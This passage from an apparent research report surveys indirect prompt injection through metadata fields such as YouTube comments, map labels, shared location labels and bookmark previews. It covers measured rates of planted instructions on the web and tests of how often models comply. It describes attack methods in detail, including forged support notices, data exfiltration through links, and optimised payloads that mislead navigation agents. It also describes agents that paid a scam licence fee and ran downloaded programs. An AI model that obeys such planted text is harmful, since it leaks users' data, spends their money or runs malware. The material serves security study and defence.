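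The post says that the first version worked after a few attempts but gives no success rate. It is also the only first-hand account, including of Google's reply.

### Why Google did not call it a security bug

By that account, Google said in response to the first report that the attack "required social engineering" and that it would not track the problem as a security bug. Social engineering means tricking a person into doing something harmful, such as revealing a password. Google gave the same answer after the researcher added the link.

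Google's view is defensible, because no title leaves the channel unless the creator clicks a link to an unfamiliar site, and no single product can prevent the many ways people are tricked into clicking links. Google's reward programme for bugs in AI products, launched in October 2025, gives examples with more serious results. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* mentions a planted prompt that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. The AI Studio leak that Google fixed in 2024 worked by making the browser load an image, which happens without a click. Google may be distinguishing attacks that need a click from those that don't, though it has not publicly said so in this case.

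The researcher replied that social engineering means winning a victim's trust in the attacker, whereas here the creator never sees the attacker's comment and trusts Google's product. He has the better argument. The leak is less serious than one that needs no action, because it requires a click, but Ask Studio shows the false notice before anybody clicks, and so has already presented a stranger's words as its own. Google DeepMind (2025) has called indirect prompt injection a real cybersecurity problem, although its example is closer to the version with the link. It describes an email with hidden instructions meant to make an assistant share private data or misuse its permissions.

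He proposes passing comments to the model as untrusted data, with clear role boundaries. That would probably help, but he is too optimistic in calling it "pretty straightforward". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that the style of a text can outweigh the tag that marks its source, and a comment written like a support notice could well have that effect.

Ask Studio was still running in late November 2026, when YouTube began letting creators start a second query while the assistant worked on the first (Hutchinson, 2026, *YouTube enables simultaneous queries in Ask Studio*). Google does not appear to have said whether the comment attack still works.

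### Owning the video or only writing under it

| Planted text | What the attacker needs | What the victim does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, 2023 | A video of their own, or permission to edit its captions | Asks ChatGPT with VoxScript to summarise that video | A joke, song lyrics or a new persona in the chat |
| Comment, first version, 2026 | An account that can comment on the victim's video | Clicks a suggested question in Ask Studio | A false notice at the top of the answer |
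| Comment with a link, 2026 | The same account and a web server | Clicks the question, then the link | A video title reaches the attacker |

Someone who plants text in a transcript has to make a video and wait for people to summarise it, and cannot easily choose who does so except by sending a link to a particular victim. A commenter can target a channel by writing under its videos, and the channel's owner will be the one who reads the summary of the comments. The owner's assistant also has access to unpublished material, whereas a viewer's agent may have nothing private to reveal if its only tool fetches transcripts.

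The owner of a video has more room to hide an instruction, though, because a long transcript can surround a planted sentence with thousands of ordinary words, and some input filters check only part of a long text. The owner also decides whether the sentence stays up. A creator can delete a planted comment or close the comments, although closing them would remove the viewers' opinions that Ask Studio is supposed to summarise. On a popular video, the planted comment would also have to compete with thousands of others, and the Ask Studio report does not give the number of comments under the test video.

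## What can map labels and saved bookmarks carry?

A map label is much shorter than a transcript, but it can reach many apps because they use the same free map. An agent may therefore receive a place name that a stranger typed into a service the agent's user has never heard of. The text in a saved bookmark usually comes from the saved page, but it is stored in the library of the person who saved it, where an agent has good reason to trust it.

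### How people write on a map

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. Each feature, such as a road or a café, has tags, which are pairs of a key and a value. A café might have the key "name" with the value "Blue Door". Editors can type any text as a value. Packt's *Tagging*, a chapter of an older handbook, gives a limit of 255 characters, which is enough for several copies of the heron sentence.

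The "description" tag has the most room for ordinary prose. The OpenStreetMap Wiki says the tag is for map users, recommends three sentences at most, and bans advertising. Some apps show the description in a pop-up, so many people who look at the place never see it. One of the wiki's sample descriptions dates the First Fleet's landing in Australia to 1741 instead of 1788, and an agent that read such a tag might repeat the error.

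Businesses already put unwanted text in the description field on maps. In *Finding SEO spam in OSM*, volunteer mapper Friendly_Ghost (2023) describes searching the map for sales phrases such as "award winning". Other volunteers helped remove roughly 700 descriptions. A reader commented that somebody had pasted the same description into the map entries for 1,500 public telephones in Germany.

OpenStreetMap publishes every edit immediately and relies on other mappers to check it afterwards. Mapbox, which supplies maps to app makers, gave figures for bad edits in a State of the Map talk, *Can we validate every change on OSM* (2018). The slides list 160 spam incidents and 50 obscene labels per million changes, with about two million features changing each day.

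Companies that use the map often keep their own copy and check changes before accepting them. Facebook's *MaRS*, an engineering article from 2019, describes a system that approved about 1.6 billion of 1.8 billion changed features without human review. It checked whether a tag change significantly altered the feature and whether a new name contained profanity. An instruction without profanity in the description of a park bench could pass both checks. Facebook also applied looser checks to changes that had stayed in place for a long time, which would help an attacker whose text nobody had noticed.

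### How one label reached Snapchat

On 10 August 2018, an OpenStreetMap user gave New York City and several of its landmarks antisemitic and neo-Nazi names (The Map Room, *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox*, 2018). *Why you can't always trust your handy map app* (Nakashima, 2018), an Associated Press report, counts more than 80 such changes across New York and elsewhere. Another contributor reversed them in less than two hours, and OpenStreetMap blocked the user.

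That did not fix the copy at Mapbox, where the changes waited in a queue for 20 days. Gundersen, writing as Mapbox's chief executive, says in *Zero tolerance for hate speech* that the company's software flagged the edits and set them aside for human review. A reviewer then approved the new label for New York City by mistake. On 30 August it appeared in Snapchat and other apps that used Mapbox's maps. Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it, but the label had been live for about four hours, and some phones kept a stored copy longer.

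Gundersen says the word check, which looked for known profanity and contentious terms, did not raise a stronger alarm because the word "Jew" also occurs in many legitimate labels. The software did mark the edit as significant because it changed a major feature. Mapbox was reviewing about 70,000 map changes on an average day and blocking about 50 incidents of vandalism, so reviewers spent most of their time on harmless edits.

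OpenStreetMap's *OSM condemns recent anti-semitic vandalism* (2018) blames delayed processing at downstream companies for the appearance of a slur across New York. A delay gives a company time to learn that an edit was bad, but only if it checks the original again before publishing. An instruction for AI agents could spread the same way and be harder to discover, because a sentence in a bench's description would attract fewer complaints than the slur.

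### Names and reviews on Google Maps

Google checks proposed changes to Maps before publishing them. According to the technology site Android Authority, the public can use the "Suggest an edit" feature to propose a new name, location, phone number, website or set of opening hours. People can also write reviews. Samantaray (2026), a Google product manager, reports in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that people contributed more than a billion reviews in 2025. Google blocked or removed 292 million reviews that broke its rules, and blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits.

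The same post, from 16 April 2026, announced that Google's Gemini models now screen suggested place names before they go live, catching, for example, social or political commentary "with local nuance". Android Authority's *Google Maps taps Gemini to crack down on political vandalism* (2026) points out that Google's policy already banned such commentary, so only the enforcement is new. It also recalls a 2016 prank that put a "Dump" Tower on the map of New York. *Google Maps*, from the German technology site heise, mentions a recent case in which local offices of the CDU, a political party, were renamed "Eierhaus" (egg house). It concludes that this could not have happened under the new system, a stronger claim than Google made.

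The announcement does not mention text addressed to AI systems. Gemini might still reject a place name that reads like a command, because it obviously isn't a name. But an attacker could address the text to Gemini itself, as in Unit 42's example of the AI ad reviewer. Google has not said how often the new check misses bad edits.

False facts are harder to recognise than commands. In August 2018 somebody renamed a US Senate office building on Google Maps after the late Senator John McCain, and Nakashima reports that the change got past both Google's software and its human reviewers. He also describes a florist in Queens whose opening hours a stranger had changed to "closed" on Valentine's Day. An agent ordering flowers would have gone to another shop, even though nothing had instructed it to. Since April 2026, Google has emailed verified, active owners about important edits to their profiles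 before publishing them, which should help in cases like the florist's.

### What a map service gives the model

Google lets developers connect Gemini to its map data, which it calls grounding. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists some of the place properties the model can use. Most of them, such as the address, opening hours, wheelchair access and whether a restaurant serves beer, leave little room for text written by a stranger. An exception is the "place answer", which Google derives from user reviews. The documentation does not explain whether the model reads the reviews themselves or only what Google extracts from them.

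The developer's program receives Gemini's answer and a list of sources. Each place source includes the place's name, and each review source has a title and a link. The review title in Google's sample is just "Google Maps Review", so the list may pass on place names but little of what reviewers wrote. Developers must show the source titles to users, who then have some chance of noticing a strange name.

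Other connectors return reviews in full. The security company Snyk audits "skills", packages of instructions that teach an agent to use a service. Snyk's *google-maps* (2026) found that one map skill has the agent read review text and outside links as part of its decision-making, and rated the skill a medium risk for this reason. An earlier Snyk audit gave the same warning about another skill with the same name. Neither audit describes an actual attack.

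A developer often can't solve the problem by dropping the reviews. In a simulated travel task from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents, the user wants the highest-rated hotels in Paris and London within a budget. *AgentSentry* (2026) explains that the planted text is in the same records as the ratings the agent needs. In the case it examines, the planted text affects only the final answer. The agent makes the same tool calls as it would without an attack, so someone monitoring those calls would see nothing wrong.

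Place names are even harder to leave out. *Structured Maps for Landmark-Based Route Instructions with LLMs* (2026) gives a model a map as text and prompts it to choose a landmark for a turn and copy the landmark's name exactly. Exact names help people find the landmark, but copying them also puts whatever a map editor typed as the name into the directions. The paper does not test an attack.

StackOne's *OpenStreetMap MCP Server for AI Agents* advertises a connector that scans every OpenStreetMap response for prompt injection with 88.7 percent accuracy. That figure doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms. The connector also lets agents create and update map data, so an agent that obeyed a planted tag could, in principle, copy the tag to other places on the map.

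### A location shared over WhatsApp

No public report appears to describe an agent obeying an instruction planted in OpenStreetMap or Google Maps. The closest documented case involves the label on a location that one person sends another in a chat.

*Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* reports a laboratory test by the security company Imperva on OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people can control through messaging apps and that can run programs on a computer. A location shared over WhatsApp has a latitude, a longitude and a label. Imperva's researchers wrote a label that began like an office address and continued with a request to download and run a program from an unfamiliar server. When the victim's account shared the location with OpenClaw, which was using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the assistant downloaded and ran the program. The program only created an empty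 file, but a real attacker could have used a harmful one.

The same request hidden in an image had failed. Imperva suggests this is because developers train models to resist familiar attacks, such as hidden text in images, and pay less attention to unusual objects, such as contact cards and locations. Formatting may also have mattered. OpenClaw put a contact's name between angle brackets but did not stop the name from containing them, so a name could appear to close its own record. Imperva says its location attack used the same idea, which resembles the forged records in Choi and colleagues' study. The test does not distinguish between the two explanations, and Imperva does not report how many attempts it made.

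The victim also has to pass the location on to the assistant, an extra step that a label in a map database wouldn't need. That seems plausible for an office address somebody wants to look up. Starting with version 2026.4.23, OpenClaw sends location labels and contact names to the model separately, as untrusted metadata. Imperva saw similar patterns in other assistants, which it did not name.

### Misdirecting a navigation agent

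In *PINA*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that turn written directions into movement, with headline success rates of 75 percent for an indoor agent and 100 percent for an outdoor one. These rates are not direct evidence about map labels, because the paper never mentions map data as the way in. It says only that attackers can put text into "external input channels", and its procedure combines the planted text with the user's navigation instruction.

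The indoor agent was NavGPT, which the team ran with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. The outdoor agent was a system for aerial navigation, and the paper does not name its model. The attacker builds a simulator that resembles the target and improves the planted text in a loop:

1. The simulator runs the agent with a candidate text and scores the damage to its route.
2. A second language model, Llama 2 with seven billion parameters, measures how much the text changes the words it predicts and which words have the most effect.
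3. The software turns both results into feedback and rewrites the text.
4. The loop repeats until the damage passes a threshold or the rounds run out.

Liu and colleagues optimised the text against NavGPT with GPT-3.5, where it worked 75 percent of the time. It worked just as often with GPT-4, so the attacker did not need access to the exact model. Adding a reminder of the agent's original goal before each instruction lowered the success rate with GPT-3.5 only slightly, to 68.8 percent.

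The results depend heavily on what counts as success. The paper scores routes by whether the agent reaches its goal and how direct its path is. NavGPT with GPT-3.5 was already poor at finding its way, scoring 14.3 out of 100 before the attack and 3.56 after it. Its average navigation error hardly changed, rising from 8.49 to 8.76. The outdoor agent always succeeded without an attack, so any deviation counted as a complete failure, which helps explain the 100 percent figure. The damage was clearer for that agent, because its error rose from 0 to 81.55.

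The simplest attack in the comparison, labelled "naive", is probably a better guide to what an ordinary vandal could do. It succeeded in 25 percent of cases with GPT-3.5 and none with GPT-4. Someone writing on a public map would also have to fit the text into the field, get it past the map's checks and attach it to a place that the agent looked up, none of which the study tested.

### What a bookmark contains

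A bookmark service stores a page's address and title, and often a summary and a picture. When someone saves a link, the service usually fetches the page and copies the title, summary and picture from its preview tags. These are lines in the page's code, often in a format called Open Graph, that specify how other software should present a link. Chat apps use them to make the card that appears under a link, but browsers don't display them as part of the page.

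The site's owner normally controls these tags, but the site's software may fill them with text from users. For example, the uploader often writes the title shown in a video link's preview, so a stranger can get text into a preview without owning a website. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions in page metadata on the live web.

Suppose the woman with the cycling newsletter saves an article about bicycle lights in March, and its summary tag contains the heron sentence. The bookmark service copies the sentence into her library. In October she asks her agent to find the article, and the agent receives the sentence in a tool result from her own account. Even if the website deleted the sentence in April, the stored copy would still contain it. A service that refetches pages would correct the copy, but could also bring in a payload somebody added after she saved the link.

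The connector's developer could easily treat everything in the library as the user's own words. The agent would then give the stranger's sentence more authority than it would give the same sentence in a web search result. To avoid this, the connector could keep the copied title and summary separate from anything the user wrote, such as tags and notes. Shared collections need more care because another member may have written a note or tag.

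*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested preview text with an agent that used it immediately. When a user asked the agent to summarise a page, the agent's software put the page's title, preview tags and other text into the context. One of these fields contained an instruction to send secret data from the context to an outside server. The researchers ran each of 16 versions of the attack 30 times.

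In the simplest version, the instruction worked in all 30 runs when it was in the title and in 29 when it was in the preview tags. Some versions told the agent to split the secret into four parts and send each one separately, which reduced success to 83 percent for the title and 60 percent for the preview tags. Across all versions, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, compared with none of 120 runs on harmless pages. In 95 percent of successful attacks, the answer the user saw looked normal.

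These rates are a poor guide to what current agents would do. The agent used qwen2.5:7b, a small model, with the secret in plain view and a system prompt that explained little beyond how to call tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that this setup favoured the attacker. They also call their rates a lower bound because they used simple payloads, but a more careful agent could still resist many more attacks than theirs did.

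The paper describes the attack as text entering the context without the user asking for it, but the user in its test did ask about the page. The test also didn't involve a saved link. It shows that a model can act on a preview title or summary, but not what happens when that text comes back months later among dozens of other bookmarks.

### Links that contain a prompt

The address in a bookmark can also contain a prompt. Many AI assistants accept web addresses that end with a prompt, which fills the chat box when someone opens the link. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were using such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. The prompts combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations.

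Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind (the report's introduction says "over 50") from 31 companies. These were real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Free tools let any website add the buttons. The figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

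When someone clicks such a link, the company's prompt enters the conversation as the user's own request. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still follow it, because it arrives as an instruction. Microsoft did not study bookmark services, but someone might bookmark the link for its promised summary and open it weeks later without checking the address. An agent that only lists the user's bookmarks would instead receive the prompt as data, inside a long web address.

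| Field | Who writes it | Who sees it | Does it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenStreetMap name | Any editor | Everyone who looks at that part of the map | Yes, if the agent receives the map as text, sometimes through another company's copy |
| OpenStreetMap description | Any editor, often the business itself | People who open the place's details, in apps that show them | Only if the connector returns this tag |
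| Google Maps place name | The business, or anyone whose suggested edit passes Google's review | Everyone who looks up the place | Yes |
| Google Maps review | Account holders | People who read the listing | As a "place answer" in Google's grounding; in full through some other connectors |
| Label on a location shared in a chat | The sender | The recipient, though the planted part stayed out of sight in Imperva's test | Yes, and OpenClaw now marks it as untrusted |
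| Bookmark title and summary | Usually the page's owner or a user of that site | The person who saved the link | Yes, if the connector returns them |
| Bookmark tags and notes | The person who saved the link, or other members of a shared collection | Anyone with access to the collection | Yes, if the connector returns them |
| Bookmark address | Whoever made the link | Anyone who checks it before clicking | As data when an agent lists it; as the user's request when a click opens an assistant |

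## How common are such instructions on the live web?

In most of the documented attacks through these fields, researchers planted the text themselves as a test. Several teams have searched archives of public web pages for instructions planted by other people. In the most detailed count, published in April 2026, Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. Site operators wrote most of these instructions. The search missed most of the services where strangers fill in metadata fields, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is there.

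### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages collected by software that follows links. Khodayari and colleagues processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named servers, such as the one behind a shop's website). Because such software can miss servers that no page links to, the team also used Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning internet addresses.

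The search had four steps:

1. The researchers collected wordings from earlier studies, blog posts and published demonstrations. Typical ones tell a model to disregard its earlier instructions or take on a new role. Swapping in synonyms brought the list to 3,963 phrases.
2. Their software looked for all the phrases in a single pass over the Common Crawl data, including the parts of each response that browsers don't display. For Censys and Shodan, the team used those services' own search functions. Together the three sources gave 31,206 matches.
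3. For each match, the software saved the surrounding text and its place in the page's code, then grouped matches that shared both.
4. Two reviewers sorted the groups. They accepted a match if the text worked as an instruction to a machine, and rejected it if the page only quoted or explained such an instruction.

The matches needed review because only 43 percent of those in Common Crawl were real injections. Many of the others came from pages about prompt injection, such as tutorials and news articles.

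Common Crawl alone contained 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. About one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 had at least one. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would encounter an instruction roughly every three and a half years, but agents don't choose pages at random. Although the 10,000 most popular sites had lower rates than the rest, some kinds of site, including job boards and shops, had higher rates even among popular sites.

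The Internet Archive had year-old copies of 8,620 of the affected pages, and 65.8 percent of those copies already contained a planted instruction. People also reuse the same wordings, and 54 of these account for 95 percent of the collection. The most common, a request for random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts.

### Which parts of a page carry them

| Where the instruction was | What this part is for | Instructions | Hosts |
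|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | Technical lines that a server sends before the page itself | 7,887 | 1,648 |
| HTML elements | The ordinary building blocks of a page, such as paragraphs and links | 4,608 | 330 |
| Structured data | Machine-readable blocks, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | 76 |
| Comments in the code | Notes that browsers ignore | 675 | 48 |
| Page metadata | Descriptions of the page: 213 instructions in meta tags and 8 in titles | 221 | 68 |

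The 70 percent figure is the total for every row except HTML elements, since the other rows all count as text that browsers don't display on the page. Most of the instructions in HTML elements were hidden too. When the team reloaded those pages in January 2026, page styling hid 2,703 of the 4,608 instructions, for example by giving the text the same colour as its background. Only 236 were visible, and nearly all the rest were no longer on the page.

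Many of the instructions in page metadata were in the preview tags that bookmark services copy. Alt text hardly appears, with only one image element in the count. The paper prints one example of planted alt text, a request that the model adopt an ethical framework set out on the same page. The page belongs to a company that describes itself as "ethics first", so the company probably wrote the alt text itself.

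Headers, the lines a server sends before a page, are the largest group, but users normally cannot write them. For example, someone who uploads a photo can fill in its description but has no control over the photo service's headers. Structured data is less clear-cut, because a marketplace's software may build it from a seller's listing. The paper does not report how many of the 1,996 instructions there came from users.

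### Who wrote them

For the instructions in Common Crawl, the team also worked out who had put them there:

| Author | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Third parties whose content a platform hosts, such as job postings | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users who comment or post on forums, blogs and social media | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

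Strangers wrote 2,344 of the instructions, or 19 percent, in job postings and comments, which are both user-supplied text. That share depends heavily on what one counts, because an operator can add the same instruction to thousands of pages by changing one server setting, while a commenter usually affects one page. Excluding the 5,408 header cases in Common Crawl, which no stranger could have written, raises the strangers' share to 35 percent. Counted by host, the share is 37 percent, since user-supplied instructions appeared on 106 of the 285 hosts.

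The job postings and similar content were concentrated on 25 platforms, with an average of 82 affected pages each, while the comments were spread thinly, with fewer than two affected pages per host. A platform that checks its listings for planted text could remove many instructions at once, but no single site could do much about the comments.

None of these figures is a rate. The 1.8 percent is the share of planted instructions that came from user interactions, not the share of comments that contain one. Calculating the share of comments would require the number of comments in the 1.2 billion pages, which the paper does not give.

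### What a web crawl leaves out

Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawlers. Google notes in its study of the archive that this excludes most social media. The archive therefore lacks most alt text on X.

Many agents also get text without opening a web page. A crawl of ordinary pages captures little of what GIF, map and transcript connectors return, except where a website displays the same text. It cannot reach location labels in a private chat or the titles of a user's saved bookmarks.

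Because the search relied on a list of phrases, it would probably also have missed the heron sentence, which asks for a word at the end of every answer and doesn't tell the model to forget anything. It would probably have missed a false caption, too, or a YouTube comment that poses as a notice from support staff. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed disguised text and text in languages other than English, and that they did not search images. A site can also send an instruction only to particular AI agents and serve crawlers a harmless page.

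The phrase list also affects the paper's conclusions about style, because a search for phrases that cancel earlier instructions will mostly find text that tries to replace the model's task outright. The team found that 99 percent of the instructions do this, and took it as a sign that planted text is rarely subtle. The paper describes its total as a lower bound, which is fair for the public web. The total provides almost no information about user-supplied fields on closed services, where the true number could be large or close to zero.

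### What the planted text asks for

| Purpose | Typical request | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | Produce random, repeated or endless output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Data protection | Do not copy this text or train on it | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Bot detection | Include a set phrase, or open a particular address | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | Drop the current task, for no obvious reason | 2,632 | 121 |
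| Promotion | Recommend a product, cite this page or write a good review | 1,521 | 139 |
| Data theft | Reveal the system prompt or secret keys | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because one instruction can have several purposes. Disruption and data protection overlap especially often. The collection covers 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 must have text with both labels. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but much of it seems to come from site owners who want to spoil their pages for companies that copy them. One instruction asks for random numbers and then claims that anyone who trains a model on the site gives up their intellectual property.

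Defensive instructions can still interfere with someone's agent. Some employers' job postings, for example, ask AI systems to begin an application with a phrase that reveals an AI wrote it. An employer may have good reason to do this, but an applicant whose agent obeys could lose the job without knowing why. On the applicants' side, 48 instructions on 23 hosts were meant to promote a job candidate.

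Openly destructive instructions and attempts to steal data were rare. The disruption row includes 157 instructions to run commands, some of which would delete files or database tables. Of the 13 attempts at data theft, nine asked for the system prompt and four for secrets such as keys. All these figures count attempts. The team tested whether models comply separately, in 5,200 trials.

### Is it getting worse?

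Google searched several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages, and published its findings in April 2026. It used a list of common phrases to find candidates, had Gemini judge whether the text looked out of place, and had people check the results. The purposes resembled those in the other study and included pranks, attempts at promotion and notes to help AI systems write better summaries. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading.

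Google also found a small number of instructions meant to steal data or destroy files. It classes these as malicious, a category that grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and only the second would be good evidence of a trend. Editions of Common Crawl also differ in the pages they contain, so some of the change may come from which pages the crawler visited. Google describes the attacks as unsophisticated and notes that its example of data theft came from a website author running an experiment.

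Security companies have published more alarming examples, but examples can't show how common the attacks are. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that one contained a PayPal link and full instructions for paying a fixed $5,000. Another was designed to make a coding assistant delete files.

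One of Forcepoint's ten cases was in a metadata field, a meta tag used to steer agents with payment powers towards a donation link, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The site's owner normally controls that tag, so this too is weak evidence about what strangers write. Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling, but neither it nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Mascellino (July 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had also found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into cryptocurrency payments.

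Unit 42 used telemetry, data from a company's own monitoring, to identify 22 techniques for wording or hiding payloads. It grades each attack from low to critical by the action requested, because defenders can seldom see which techniques succeed. An attack graded "critical" may therefore never have worked. The article opens with a directive to AI agents to treat its examples as educational and not follow them. A search for text addressed to AI systems would also find that directive, and someone would have to decide whether to count it.

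### Why the header counts differ

Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 instructions in headers, which looks hard to reconcile with a newer scan by the security company Signals Corps. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the company read the headers of 217 million responses from Common Crawl's September 2026 edition and found only 30 sites that had sent an injection attempt. The attempts from 22 of those sites were pranks.

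Much of the gap arises because Andrews counts sites, while the figure of 7,887 includes every instruction, even when the same one is repeated across a site's pages. Those instructions came from 1,648 hosts.

Most of the remaining difference comes from how the hosts were found. Common Crawl supplied only 285 of the hosts in the older study, counting all types of instruction, so at least 1,363 of the 1,648 header hosts must have come from Censys and Shodan. The team had searched those two services for planted phrases, which is a useful way to collect examples but can't give a rate. The header name X-LLM appeared on 1,017 hosts, and a request to repeat a fixed string for ever appeared on 1,018. These are probably the same text, and a single company or piece of software may have put it on all those servers.

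Adjusted for the number of pages processed, the studies roughly agree. In the older study's Common Crawl data, operators had planted instructions on 179 hosts, so at most 179 could have sent them in headers. That study processed about 5.5 times as many pages as Signals Corps, and 179 divided by 5.5 is about 32, close to Signals Corps' 30. The closeness is partly luck, because the number of sites does not shrink in exact proportion to the number of pages sampled, and the two crawls are eleven months apart.

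The studies also classified headers differently, which may have affected their totals. Khodayari and colleagues accepted every header match as real without reviewing it, because they reasoned that such phrases have no ordinary use there. Andrews sorted headers by what they tried to do and found that most were harmless. Of the 7,959 sites that sent a header aimed at AI systems, 7,271 pointed to another resource, such as an llms.txt file, in which a site describes itself to language models. In a follow-up scan of those files on 113,457 sites, Signals Corps found two injection attempts. Its low counts are more believable because the company sells protection for agents and would have gained more from alarming numbers.

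Some servers already distinguish AI systems from human visitors. In the header scan, 139 sites sent a header recording whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had labelled Common Crawl's crawler as one. A server that can do this could also send agents different text from what people see. ilsoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI* describes an unusual header from the scan, which belonged to a research trap called AgentPwn. The header was worded as part of a security check and included a suggested command for the agent to run, which would have downloaded and started a legitimate security scanner.

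## How often do models act on them?

When models only have to summarise a page, they rarely follow instructions planted on the live web. Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 instructions from their collection on 13 models, and 81 of the 5,200 trials succeeded, or 1.6 percent. Other experiments from 2026 report much higher attack success rates, the share of trials in which the model did what the attacker wanted. Many used text that researchers had designed to succeed, gave the model tools, or planted false facts as well as instructions.

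### One hundred instructions from real pages

The team removed duplicates from its collection, drew 100 instructions at random and took one page for each. It asked every model to summarise every page in four different forms, then read all the answers.

| Form of the page | What the model receives | Followed the instruction | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The page's words without its code | 3.9% | 0.7% |
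| Snapshot | A structured outline of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | The page's code, including tags and comments | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | The code and the server's headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Plain text probably did worst because the conversion removes signs that somebody wanted to hide the instruction. For example, a shop's page might contain an instruction in white letters on a white background. In the HTML, the model also receives the styling code that makes the letters white. In plain text, the instruction follows the product description like any other sentence.

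The low rates for HTML and raw responses overstate how well models resisted the attack. These forms are much longer than plain text, and some pages were too long for a model to take in at once. The model then produced no usable summary, and the trial counted as a failed attack.

If models had followed the instruction in 3.9 percent of the failed trials, as they did with plain text, the rate would rise from 1.1 to about 1.9 percent for HTML and from 0.2 to about 1.2 percent for raw responses. Both would still be well below the rate for plain text, so the page's code does seem to help. This correction is rough and may be too small, because small models had the most trouble with long pages and were also the most likely to follow the instruction.

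Small models followed the instruction in 8.0 percent of plain-text trials, compared with 2.4 to 3.4 percent for the other groups. Across all four forms, the rate was 4.2 percent for small models, 1.2 percent for large ones, and 0.6 percent for both medium-sized and closed-source models. Medium-sized models followed the instruction less often than large ones, so size alone doesn't reliably predict how often a model will comply.

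Closed-source models flagged the planted text most often, in 25.1 percent of trials, while small models flagged it in only 4.8 percent. But in six cases a model identified the instruction as malicious and still complied, for example by switching to German. Counting warnings as successful defences would therefore overestimate a model's safety.

These figures don't translate directly to metadata fields. Converting a page to plain text usually discards alt text and preview tags along with the code, so 3.9 percent is not an estimate for either. A photo's description in a tool result has a field name, which might help the model, but it lacks the styling code that could reveal an attempt to hide something. The models Khodayari and colleagues tested also had no tools, and the study measured only whether the injected text changed a summary.

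### A three-dollar licence key

The security company Zscaler built an agent that could browse the web and make payments, and tested it on two malicious sites the company had found online. Mascellino reported the results on 6 July 2026.

The first site posed as the documentation for a Python library. Its owner had filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. The page's structured data contained a claim that developers needed a three-dollar licence key to fix an error. A second copy of the claim was off the edge of the screen. The site displayed its card and cryptocurrency payment options to human visitors, so it could cheat people as well as agents.

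Zscaler asked the agent to help with coding problems and ran it with 26 models in a closed test environment with no real money. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might have paid on another attempt.

The agent had no spending limit, which made the test harder than many real deployments, but a limit would have to be very low to stop a three-dollar payment. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that he suspected the attackers had chosen small amounts for this reason.

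Zscaler's results come from its own test agent, although it describes them as evidence of "measurable real-world impact". Nobody has shown that a real user's agent paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Victims could still have paid by card, since card payments would not appear in that wallet.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text told AI systems that the fake address was the official one, and the page's preview tags made the same pretence. Zscaler removed the payment tool and asked the models which addresses they could trust for DeBank:

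- With the genuine site available for comparison, none of the 26 models accepted the fake one.
- With other web sources but not the genuine address, GPT-5.4 accepted it.
- With only the fake page, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it.

An agent can sometimes check metadata against another source itself. If a map lists a florist as closed on Valentine's Day, the agent can check the florist's own website. A photo description that names the photographer would be much harder to check, because there may be no other record of who took the picture.

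### A sixth question and a weak battery

The instruction to buy a licence key worked partly because it looked like a step in the user's coding task. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested a milder version of this by giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz and asking for a complete set of worked answers. The printed quiz had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the PDF also contained text that software could extract but a reader could not see.

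Some of the hidden text instructed AI systems to do things such as identify their provider and version. The hidden text also included an ordinary sixth question, a quadratic equation, which both assistants solved. Neither assistant reproduced a requested phrase, complied with a request involving a cryptographic signature or visibly answered the question about its identity. Neither added a sixth answer when given the clean version of the quiz.

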